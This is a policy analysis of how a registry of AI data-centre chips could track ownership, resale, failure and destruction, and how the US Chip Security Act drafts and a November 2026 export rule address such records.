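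The public copy of the agreement for the $3.1 billion loan names the borrower and the banks but redacts the four data-centre sites. The lenders get more detail. The attachments include a spreadsheet of GPU depreciation, a schedule of purchase orders, and a standard form for reporting construction and installation. A registry could ask for copies of the construction and installation reports, which a borrower has good reason to get right because its loan depends on them.

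Under the same agreement, CoreWeave may let another party hold title to the equipment to obtain a tax exemption, as long as the borrower's side or the lenders' agent has first claim on the equipment. In the United States, that party is often a local development authority. A registry could then correctly list a county agency as the owner of thousands of GPUs that the agency has never used and does not control.

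Lenders also sell their loans. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) notes that investors can trade the CoreWeave loan on a secondary market. Updating 1,024 entries whenever a fund sold its share would be pointless, so the registry should record only the collateral agent, the company that holds the claim on behalf of all the lenders.

A financing model described in Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* would come much closer to a registry. A special-purpose company owns the GPUs, a data centre stores them, and a digital token represents legal title to each GPU. A lender can accept the tokens as security. This would solve the problem of identifying individual GPUs, but a token's holder would still rely on the data centre to confirm that the GPU was there.

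### Insolvency and company sales

Lenders often require the GPUs securing a loan to belong to a "bankruptcy-remote" company, one that should not go bankrupt if its parent does. CoreWeave's $2.3 billion loan in 2023 went to such a company, according to *How the GPU Became Collateral* in Data Gravity, an investor's newsletter. By the newsletter's rough estimate, 70,000 to 100,000 GPUs secured the loan.

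This structure protects lenders, but if the cloud company in the example failed, a registry could have nobody to ask about the GPUs. The subsidiary would still own all 1,024, but the staff who ran the servers and updated the registry would have worked for the parent. A court might appoint a trustee who could sell the GPUs without owning them, or the lenders' agent might seize them. The registry would need to record who had authority to sell and require a count before any sale. The count would have to be quick, because the GPUs lose value while creditors wait.

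Bird & Bird warn that lenders could flood the market if many of them seized and sold GPUs at once. Officials would then have to screen unusually many buyers when the failed companies had the fewest staff to answer questions.

The sale of a healthy company can change who controls its chips without changing the registry. If an investor buys all the shares of the subsidiary, the subsidiary still owns the same 1,024 GPUs and every entry remains correct. The five-step procedure never starts because no seller has transferred a chip. The registry will show the change only if companies must also report new controlling shareholders.

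### Swaps, shipments and small lots

When a GPU fails under warranty, a technician usually fits a replacement and returns the failed module to the maker, which may repair it and send it to a different customer. If 5 per cent of the GPUs failed each year (an assumption), the cloud company would make about 51 swaps a year. Each swap would need two linked reports, one for the failed module and one for its replacement. If the company forgot to report them, its total would still be 1,024, but after a year about 51 entries would list GPUs that were somewhere else.

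Each shipment's registry entry needs a delivery deadline as well as a status. A consignment that has been "in transit" for three months may be held up at customs or may have been stolen, and officials can't tell which from the registry without a report from the carrier. Large orders also travel in parts, so buyers should be able to confirm each delivery separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that customs agencies compare shipments with the registry and seize undeclared chips. This check would not depend on the buyer or the seller, but it would work only at borders.

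After a few years, the cloud company may sell its servers one at a time. GPUs bought in a single order of 1,024 would then be sold in 128 orders of eight, perhaps to 128 buyers that have never had registry accounts. A rule that exempted orders of fewer than ten GPUs would exclude every sale, and one buyer could gradually reassemble the whole cluster through small purchases. OHGOOD would largely avoid this problem by keeping expensive data-centre chips on the register whatever the order size. The registry could also add up purchases over a year, but it would have to know which buyers had the same owner.

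### Beneficial ownership

A beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls the registered owner. The difference matters because the companies that own AI chips are often shell companies. The borrower in CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, whose name reveals its parent. In the loan for OpenAI's servers, the company that pledges its shares is CCAC VII Holdco LLC, whose name reveals almost nothing about who controls it.

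Such companies are common and usually legitimate. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) reports that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets in under two years, partly by using special-purpose companies. An alert for every unfamiliar company with no employees would therefore mostly flag ordinary financing arrangements.

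Asking for the controlling owners helps, but the usual tests have gaps. Many countries ask for anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of a company, so five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the limit. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government, so an American registry would have to collect most of these names itself. Banks have checked their customers for decades and still make serious mistakes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in such checks.

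A test based on shareholdings can also miss control that comes from a contract. A tenant that has reserved all 1,024 GPUs for four years decides what they do, even though it owns no part of the subsidiary. CoreWeave's credit agreement uses a broader test, which counts the power to direct a company's management "by contract or otherwise". That test would probably still miss the tenant, because the tenant directs the GPUs but not the company's management. The registry would still need a separate field for large, long-term users.

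### Confidentiality and cost

OHGOOD favours making the whole register public so that researchers and journalists could help find false entries. It also describes narrower options in which only governments, or only the government of the country where the chips are, could read the entries.

Companies would resist full publication, and what they already withhold suggests how strongly. CoreWeave removed the data-centre sites from its credit agreement because publishing them would probably harm it competitively. It also declined to name the customers behind a later $2.6 billion loan, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Bloomberg had already reported that they were Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, so some of this information soon becomes public anyway. But a registry would reveal more than occasional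 news reports, because it would give rivals a continuous and complete record.

Anyone who could read the entries could calculate a company's computing capacity. The 1,024 GPUs, for example, can together perform about a billion billion 16-bit operations a second. By adding up a rival's deliveries, an AI developer could estimate how large a model the rival could train and roughly when it could start. Records of warranty swaps would show how often each of Nvidia's products fails, which its competitors would want to know.

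A breach could also expose the chips to theft. Thieves who knew that $30 million worth of GPUs would leave a factory on Tuesday could plan to intercept them. The OHGOOD proposal notes that someone could match register entries with public data on ships and aircraft, and suggests delaying publication or withholding the most sensitive details. Neither measure would help if an attacker copied the live database.

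Restricting access is the most useful response to these concerns. Enforcement officials could search full entries, with every search logged, while the public could see only national totals. A company buying used GPUs could enter an identifier to learn whether the seller was the registered owner, much as car buyers check for theft, without seeing the rest of the entry. However, fewer outsiders could notice errors, so the government would have to pay for more checks of its own.

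Thresholds would exempt small buyers from reporting, and reporting in batches would reduce the work for large ones. A cloud company could send one monthly file of warranty swaps and moves between its own buildings, which would also hide the exact timing from anyone who obtained the file. Sales and exports should be reported sooner, because the GPUs in the example could pass from the builder to the distributor and then to the cloud company within a month. An official who received all those reports together would learn of a suspicious buyer only after the chips had arrived.

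Convergence Analysis expects a registry to have little effect on innovation, since recording a chip does not restrict its use. That seems right for the largest owners, which could automate most reports. The burden would be heavier for small resellers, which might have to open accounts, prove who controls them and scan every module for a few sales a year. Some might stop dealing in data-centre GPUs, and others might keep trading without reporting. These resellers handle the used chips whose movements are hardest to reconstruct.

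## Recording failure, retirement and destruction

A resold chip keeps its registry entry, so officials can keep checking it. They stop checking once the chip is recorded as destroyed, because nobody expects it to respond to a message or appear in an inspector's count. If the report of destruction was false, the owner has a working chip that no one is looking for. The registry total that inspectors compare with their physical count no longer includes the chip either, so the two will match without it.

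Proposals for registries include little about recording a chip's failure, retirement or destruction. Shavit proposes that his directory be updated when chips are damaged, and that a government or an international consortium investigate if one owner loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition. He expects such cases to be rare. An owner who falsely reported that a few chips had been destroyed each month would probably never trigger an investigation. The chain of custody in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* covers a chip's manufacture, transfers, location and declared use, but includes no step for its destruction.

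### The statuses a registry needs

A chip can leave service in several ways, and most of them are reversible. The table suggests what evidence each status should require.

| Status | Evidence | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | The operator's error log | Yes, often by a restart |
| Under repair | The repairer's confirmation of receipt and a date for return | Yes |
| Stored | The site, and a seal number or a signature from the chip on request | Yes |
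| Sold for parts | The buyer's confirmation and the identifier of the processor package | Yes, if the package works or a workshop can repair it |
| Lost | A record of the search and the date of the last successful check | Yes, if somebody finds it |
| Stolen | A police report and any insurance claim | Yes, if somebody recovers it |
| Destroyed | Proof that someone broke the identified chip's die | No |

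Somebody still holds a chip in any of the first four statuses and should remain answerable for it. The entry for a chip sold for parts should follow the processor package, since a dealer may want only the circuit board or the cooler. Lost and stolen chips have no known holder, but officials should still count them as usable. A false theft report is riskier to make than a false report of loss, because it brings in the police and perhaps an insurer. The "under repair" status needs a deadline, or an owner could keep a chip listed that way for years.

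### A failed chip may work again

Engineers use "failure" for almost anything that stops a job. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from crashes during AI training, distinguishes failures that leave the hardware able to resume work from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent.

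Many of the remaining failures don't permanently disable the chip either. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the software company Lablup on 504 Nvidia B200s, counted 10 GPU faults in 55 days, based on error codes from the chips' driver software. The standard remedy was a reset or reboot for eight and a program restart for two. Operators also repeatedly kept two servers out of large jobs because they ran slowly, although they still worked. An honest owner might well retire GPUs like those, so it is harder to treat the retirement of a working chip as suspicious.

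Even physically damaged chips can return to service. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, carried by BNN Bloomberg, July 2025) described about a dozen small Chinese companies that repaired advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. The United States had banned H100 sales to China since September 2022, and Nvidia could not legally repair or replace restricted chips there, but Chinese law allowed people to buy, sell and repair them.

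One company, whose owners had spent 15 years fixing gaming GPUs, started repairing AI chips in late 2024 and was soon handling up to 500 a month. It had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another company could repair up to 200 a month, so together they could repair up to 8,400 a year. Their work included finding and repairing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts.

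The larger company charged the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 to repair each GPU. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the second-hand price of an H100 at $18,500, so a repair would cost roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the chip's resale price, if Chinese prices are similar. A broken H100 is therefore worth buying, and a registry that stopped following chips when they failed would lose track of valuable hardware.

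These capacity figures come from anonymous companies describing their own business, and Nvidia said that using restricted products without its approved support made no technical or economic sense. Chips falsely reported as destroyed would probably find buyers, but the trade isn't evidence that owners made such reports, since there was no registry to receive them. The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026) relays a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents that found over $3 billion of projects built around restricted Nvidia processors. That sum includes buildings and power equipment, and the documents do not establish how any of the chips reached China.

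### How data centres dispose of hardware

Data centres often retire chips that still work. Cao and colleagues report that operators phase out many GPUs after about three years to make room for newer models. They bought 128 used V100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100, and tested them under heavy load to remove unreliable ones. They then built a cluster that ran language models for a year. By March 2026 a V100 cost about $60, down from $10,000 at launch, but the 40-gigabyte version of the newer A100 still sold for about $1,900. Owners of recent chips have a strong reason to sell them, so a report that an owner had shredded a thousand working H100s would deserve a close look.

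A data centre usually passes old servers to a company that specialises in disposing of computer equipment. That company wipes or shreds the storage drives, tests everything else, and sells the servers and parts that work. A recycler shreds the remainder and recovers the metals. The data centre receives certificates stating what happened to its data and equipment.

Two private standards, R2 (Responsible Recycling) and e-Stewards, govern much of this work. The American non-profit SERI runs R2, and the Basel Action Network, an environmental group that campaigns against toxic waste exports, runs e-Stewards. Independent auditors check whether a company's procedures meet the standard. Both standards mainly cover pollution, workers' safety and customers' data. R2 also ranks reuse above recycling, so a certified company that receives a working H100 should normally try to find it a new user.

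A certificate of destruction is a signed statement that a company processed certain goods by a certain method on a certain date. It gives the customer someone to hold responsible if it is false. Some certificates list serial numbers, often taken from labels or the customer's own list, but one for bulk scrap may give only a weight. The auditors who certified the company did not watch it destroy those particular chips.

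Certified companies have lied about how they disposed of equipment. Total Reclaim, a large Seattle recycler with e-Stewards certification, promised its customers safe recycling while secretly shipping flat-screen monitors to Hong Kong. Its customers had paperwork for the monitors, but the Basel Action Network discovered the exports by hiding GPS trackers in old monitors. In 2019 a court sent the company's two owners to prison for fraud.

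Certificates of data destruction are no use to a chip registry, because they can be accurate even when the chips still work. A server keeps its lasting data on its drives, and a GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A company can therefore shred every drive in an eight-GPU server, issue a truthful certificate, and sell the GPUs.

### Ways to prove that a chip is gone

Witnessed shredding gives much better evidence, provided that the witness knows which chip is going into the shredder. It could work as follows.

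1. The owner lists the chips and proposes a date. Their entries stay open.
2. An inspector identifies each chip at the site. A chip that still works signs a new random number with its device key. For a dead chip, the inspector removes the cooler and compares the markings on the processor package with the maker's records.
3. The recycler shreds the chips while the inspector watches, and the inspector checks that no die has come through whole. An H100's die is a little under 3 centimetres across, so a coarse shredder might miss one. A B200 has two dies to break.
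4. The registry closes the entries only when the inspector's list matches the recycler's.

This procedure is weakest for dead chips, because they cannot produce a cryptographic signature. A dishonest owner could buy broken H100s, copy the serial numbers of working ones onto them, and have the inspector watch the broken chips being shredded in place of the working ones. Forging the package markings as well would take more skill, but workshops that already move processors between boards could probably learn to do it.

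A better way to check a dead chip is to return the package to its maker. The maker's test equipment may be able to read the number fused into the die even when the chip can no longer run a program, and the maker can compare the package with its production records. Warranty returns already provide much of this route, and BNN Bloomberg's sources put Nvidia's normal warranty at three years. Because a returned module may go back into service, the registry should list the maker as holder until someone destroys the chip. Owners in countries that Nvidia cannot legally serve could not return chips this way, and a rival government might not accept an American company's word. Security agencies may also refuse to let any hardware leave their buildings.

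Photographs are cheap but weak evidence of destruction. A picture of a crushed module doesn't show whose die was inside, an owner can send the same picture twice, and image generators can now make convincing fakes. A continuous video of a working chip signing a random number and then going into the shredder would be much better evidence. It could suit an owner with three old GPUs in a remote town, where sending an inspector would cost more than the chips.

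### Revoking the device key

The maker can also revoke a retired chip's certificate, so that anyone who checks the chip's signature knows not to accept it. A cloud customer who asks for attestation would then reject the chip, and a careful buyer of used hardware could do the same, which makes the chip harder to sell openly.

Revoking a chip's attestation key does not stop the chip from computing. Attestation is separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so an H100 can train a model without proving its identity. A buyer of smuggled chips would lose a security feature that it probably did not want. Older chips such as the A100 have no such key.

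To stop a retired chip from running, its maker would have to build it to require outside permission to work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes offline licensing among its hardware controls. Under this scheme, a chip would run only while it held a valid licence, and an authority could decline to renew the licence of any chip reported destroyed. Most chips already in use would be unaffected, because they were not built to require a licence.

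A destroyed chip cannot sign messages, so a revoked key can still help to expose a false report of destruction. The registry should keep the public key after closing the chip's entry and alert an official if the chip signs another message. This would catch careless owners, but a competent smuggler would keep the chip away from any service that requires a signature. The maker should not permanently revoke a chip's certificate until the chip is destroyed. If the maker revoked it when the chip failed, the chip could not prove its identity after being repaired and returned to service.

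### How many chips false reports could release

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and retires 5 per cent of them each year, reporting them all as destroyed. If one report in ten is false, then:

100,000 × 5% = 5,000 chips reported destroyed

5,000 × 10% = 500 working chips released each year

That is enough to fill 62 eight-GPU servers. Across a world stock equivalent to 15 million H100s, the same rates would release the equivalent of 75,000 H100s a year, more than seven times the number needed for the smaller of Barnett's training runs. The 10 per cent is an assumption, because no such registry exists yet and nobody has been able to measure how often owners would lie to one. There is some evidence about the 5 per cent.

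Recent GPU fault rates vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 32 per cent of these. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 3.3 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates a higher rate, about 9 per cent a year, from an earlier Meta job that had 220 GPU and memory failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days. Salpekar and colleagues say that faulty GPU computation has become less common since then, partly because Meta fixed specific problems and aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs.

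Lablup's ten faults amount to a rate of 13 per cent a year, but ten is a very small sample. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an illustrative rate of one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or 17.5 per cent a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many cases needing vendor repair. None of these figures counts only chips that failed for good, so they all probably overstate permanent losses.

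The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average life of 2.8 years before failure from a study of Titan, or a failure rate of about 30 per cent a year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks only at the machine's best-cooled section, where more than 95 per cent of GPUs survived three years. That implies losses of less than 2 per cent a year, though he says he has not worked out how the study handled GPUs replaced before they failed.

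*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that the laboratory had replaced roughly 8,500 of Titan's GPUs by early 2017, choosing those it thought most likely to fail. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework, two of them on the GPUs' mechanical assembly. Titan shows that an honest owner can retire nearly half its GPUs within a few years, but its hardware is too old and unusual to provide a replacement rate for modern chips.

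Owners also retire working chips because better ones exist, and they retire far more chips for this reason than because of breakdowns. If a fleet stays the same size and keeps each chip for three years, its owner replaces a third of the chips each year. Many chips last longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports five to six years of intensive use at the French supercomputer Jean Zay, followed by several years of lighter work. Amazon depreciates AI hardware over five years and some other companies use six, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. Goedecke also cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired an A100 server, although the A100 dates from 2020.

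The table repeats the calculation with these rates, again for 100,000 chips and one false report in ten.

| Basis for the yearly rate | Rate | Chips leaving service | False releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-cooled Titan GPUs (Goedecke) | Under 2% | Under 2,000 | Under 200 |
| Meta's more recent job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 3.3% | 3,300 | 330 |
| The original assumption | 5% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Meta's earlier job (Tom's Hardware) | 9% | 9,000 | 900 |
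| Six-year service life | 17% | 16,700 | 1,670 |
| Three-year service life (Cao and colleagues) | 33% | 33,300 | 3,330 |

Five per cent is a reasonable guess for chips that break down, but much too low for retirements of all kinds. The last two rows would apply only if owners reported their outdated chips as destroyed instead of selling them. A fast-growing fleet would also retire a smaller share each year, because most of its chips would still be new.

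Because honestly reported rates vary this much, false reports would be as hard to detect from totals as a foundry's false yields. In the original example, the owner reports a rate of 5 per cent instead of the true 4.5, and either would look normal. Checking every chip before destruction would be more reliable. Assuming three minutes per chip, an inspector could identify all 5,000 in about 250 hours a year, plus travel.

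## What United States law requires and what it leaves optional

An American company that buys or destroys a thousand H100s has no general duty to tell the government. US law mostly regulates chips that go abroad. BIS receives licence applications for some exports, and exporters must keep their sales records for five years in case an official asks for them. These documents describe single transactions, and no rule requires anyone to combine them into an ongoing record of where each chip is.

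The Chip Security Act would go further, and in early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in Business Standard on 4 December that Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent was needed, had agreed the day before to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, and its text was not public. Eastland's sources described the changes to the Chip Security Act as minimal, so the earlier drafts are a fair guide to its final text.

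### The bills of May 2025

The Senate's *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, is the simplest and strictest version. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product before its export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure, but it would have to verify the product's location.

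A week later Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced a nearly identical bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), or H.R. 3447. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored it.

Both bills define covered products by the classification numbers that BIS gives to controlled goods. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Two more numbers cover products that are just as powerful but that BIS controls for other reasons. Under the controls that BIS issued in October 2023, 3A090 includes any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, well below the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

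Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was not at the place named in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. This duty would not require them to look for missing chips, so a distributor that never contacted its customers after delivery would seldom have anything to report. If an export needed no licence, there might be no application to compare with the chip's real location.

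The May bills also included a process for adding a second round of requirements. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and ways to change how a chip functioned after someone had acquired it illegally. Commerce would then have two years to require any that it judged appropriate. Opponents could point to this provision specifically, because a method that slows or disables such a chip is very close to what they call a kill switch.

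### The redrafts of 2025

The sponsors removed that passage within ten weeks. A redraft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, strikes out the studies of workloads and of altering stolen chips. It adds that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also extends the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to one year.

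The redraft also says that covered products must be "secured by" a mechanism, where the May text had "outfitted with". The new wording matters because people can secure a chip without altering it, and the redraft lists four ways to do so:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that controls the chips and can account for all of them;
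- a "ping", in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip to test where it is;
- anything else that Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence.

Either a physical inventory or a ping would satisfy the redraft, but the two methods produce very different records. An inspector who counts 1,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre on a Tuesday has verified their location for that day only. If the next inventory is a year later, the owner could move the chips out on Wednesday and bring them back in time for the count. Pings could check their location every hour.

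American cloud companies would find the certificate easiest to provide. Microsoft, for example, could certify that all the chips in its own data centre in Sweden were accounted for. This is cheap and probably reliable, since such a company has little to gain from smuggling its own hardware, but the certificate need not list any serial numbers.

In late August 2025 Huizenga's proposal reappeared as a discussion draft of an amendment to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The draft was visibly unfinished, since it would have given Commerce two years to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms but only one year to report on the results. The proposal did not become law in 2025.

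### The committee's version and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main passages. The substitute keeps the one-year deadline, but the mechanism must now allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", rather than verify where the chip is.

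Huizenga included this language in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It defines a destination of concern as a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. Suppose a company in Malaysia secretly sells 500 licensed chips to a company in Thailand. A mechanism that only had to show that the chips had not gone to China could work perfectly and still miss the sale, whereas one that verified their location would have to detect it.

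The table compares the versions.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Redrafts of 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Exported AI chips, and computers containing them, in four export classes | The same, but Commerce may limit them to products marketed for AI data centres | Exported advanced chips | Exported products designed or marketed for data centres; no central processors or network switches |
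| Required mechanism | Must verify location | Must verify or permit verification of location; audits, certificates and pings all qualify | Must show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern; audits and pings both qualify | The same test, limited by what Commerce has recommended |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
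| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce must require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | The same | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Record of location and end user | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

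The later drafts are in one respect better suited to keeping a register, which needs reports of unresponsive chips in order to notice losses. Suppose an operator abroad has 1,000 chips and 40 of them stop responding. The May 2025 bills would require it to report them only if it had credible information that something was wrong. The committee's version would require it to report all 40, even without such information, once it had had a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The June amendment, however, lets Commerce decide not to create this duty.

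That amendment also gives Commerce more control over what the law requires. Commerce would begin an assessment on the day of enactment, consult industry and recommend a set of mechanisms to Congress. The requirement that follows a few months later would apply only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. Mechanisms could differ by region and company. Commerce could also waive the requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress. To do so, it would have to consult three other departments and find that the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not solved the problem of rival foreign chips.

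The Act's test depends on how a company designs or markets a product, so it leaves out some powerful hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, above the main chip control's threshold of 4,800, but Nvidia sells it for gaming. Chinese workshops rebuild gaming processors with more memory so that they can do the work of products that the Act does cover, but the Act would not apply to those processors when they leave the manufacturer.

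If the President signs the defence bill in late December 2026 and its deadlines match the June amendment's, Commerce would have until July 2027 to report, until September to propose rules and until December to require the first mechanisms. Every version limits the first mechanisms to techniques feasible on the date of enactment. A better method that appeared in the spring of 2027 might therefore have to wait for the second round, which Commerce could take until the end of 2028 to assess and until the end of 2030 to require. Rehman objects to this timetable and to the word "periodic", because owners who know when auditors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could, however, act sooner than the deadlines require.

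### Why the power to keep a record is not a registry

Every version of the Act lets Commerce "maintain a record" of covered products that includes each one's location and current end user. It also lets Commerce verify the products' ownership and location, and require companies to supply the information needed for the record. This provision is the only part of the Act that resembles a registry, and its wording has hardly changed since May 2025.

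Under the law, the Secretary of Commerce "may" keep a record, so a Secretary who never opened one would break no law, and a later Secretary could close one that a predecessor had started. The law also sets no deadline for creating the record. BIS was already badly short of resources, according to the Senate finding reported in Tom's Hardware, and an agency short of resources usually puts legally required work first.

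Even a willing Secretary would have to decide what counts as the record. The drafters of the August 2025 version had not settled this. They left two alternatives in the text, a record of each export or transfer and a record of each licence or application. Beside the clause on supplying information, they also left a bracketed note: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

A record of licences would differ greatly from a record of each chip. For example, an exporter might get a licence to ship 10,000 H100s to a company in Malaysia. A record of licences would have one line for it, with the quantity, the buyer and an address. If the company then took delivery of only 8,000, moved 500 to a second building and returned 40 to Nvidia under warranty, the line would still show 10,000 H100s at the first address. A record of each chip would have 8,000 entries, and 540 of them would have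 changed since delivery.

The Act leaves most of the registry's design open. It requires the record to include location and current end user, but not an identifier for each chip, the legal owner, the holder if different, the chip's status, or the date of the last check. Commerce could add these fields by regulation. It would also have to decide who reports a resale, how quickly they must report it, and what happens when a seller's figures differ from a buyer's.

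Under the May 2025 bills, only companies with a licence or other authorisation would have to supply information for the record. The June amendment would extend this duty to almost everyone who handles a chip bound for a foreign country, including its designer, the distributors that sell it and the firms that guard it. Commerce could start a serious registry by asking Nvidia for serial numbers, a server builder for a list of the modules in each server and a distributor for a list of its customers, then comparing their answers.

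Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with verifying a treaty later. The case for leaving the record optional is weaker than the case for flexibility about how to verify a chip's location. Engineers disagree about how well a chip can prove its location, so Congress has some reason to let Commerce choose the method. But nobody disputes that Commerce can store a list of serial numbers, buyers and addresses. A compulsory record could start with that list and accept better evidence of location as it became available.

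### Chips that stay in the United States

Huizenga's amendment expressly does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The earlier drafts have the same effect because they tie the mechanism to an export, reexport or foreign transfer. So the five large American companies that, by Epoch AI's estimate, own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power would not have to report anything about the chips they keep in the United States.

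Domestic resale would also go unrecorded. Once the 1,024 H100s in the earlier example reached Ohio, the cloud company could sell them to 128 small buyers without triggering any duty under the Act. If one of those buyers later exported eight chips openly, the Act would apply, but the record would start with that export and omit the earlier owners. If the buyer smuggled the chips out instead, there would be no record. A domestic register would at least identify the last person who had declared ownership of them.

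The Act also has no procedure for recording a chip's destruction. The June amendment mentions disposal once, where it requires American companies that certify their own foreign chips to keep secure control of them until disposal. It doesn't define disposal or require proof of it. Shredded chips and chips that smugglers have unplugged would both fail to respond to a ping. If Commerce required a report whenever a check failed, it would receive reports of both and would need a way to close the cases where the chip had been legitimately destroyed.

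Chips already abroad are another gap. The May 2025 bills would require a mechanism before a chip is next exported or transferred, so a chip that reached Singapore in 2024 and stayed with the same user would not need one. The later wording covers a product "that is exported", which does not clearly include products shipped earlier.

In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, Convergence Analysis examined a broader domestic scheme that would start with the few American vendors. It considered domestic registration easier, and foreign transfers much harder to follow. The Chip Security Act addresses foreign transfers first and leaves out domestic registration.

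Politics helps explain this sequence. Export control law already lets the government put conditions on chips that leave the country, and members of both parties want to keep those chips from reaching China. Requiring companies to report chip sales within the United States would need different legal authority and would burden many more American voters. Executive Order 14110 required reports on large domestic computing clusters until it was revoked.

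A combined scheme would be more useful than either part. American vendors would register each chip when they made it, American buyers would confirm domestic sales, and exporters would transfer existing entries to foreign buyers. Commerce could then estimate how many chips should still be in the country by subtracting recorded exports from recorded production. Under the Act alone, it would know only the exports, and only if it chose to record them.

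### The November 2026 rule

While Congress considered the bill, BIS changed its own regulations with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls large data centres abroad and also tightened the checks on foundries. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries that they could not lawfully buy, and Eastland describes the rule as a first step towards keeping them away from clusters that could train advanced models.

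The data-centre control begins above 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent reportedly rents in the Osaka area have a combined TPP of about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested a similar threshold of one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, for a data centre to count under a treaty.

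BIS therefore now has a legal reason to know how many chips each large foreign site contains, which it lacked when it controlled only individual shipments. A site threshold is hard to apply without a count. An operator with 700 H100s is below the threshold but would cross it by adding eight servers, perhaps bought second-hand from another operator in the same country. Export papers would show the original purchase but not the second-hand one, while a register that recorded in-country transfers would show both.

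The rule also requires licences for exports to particular countries. Before the chips move, the licence applicant tells BIS who is selling, what they are selling, who will receive it and for what purpose. This information is useful for a registry, and applicants have a strong reason to supply it because they cannot ship without approval. But the application describes only the planned export, so it does not show whether the buyer later resells the chips or moves them to another building.

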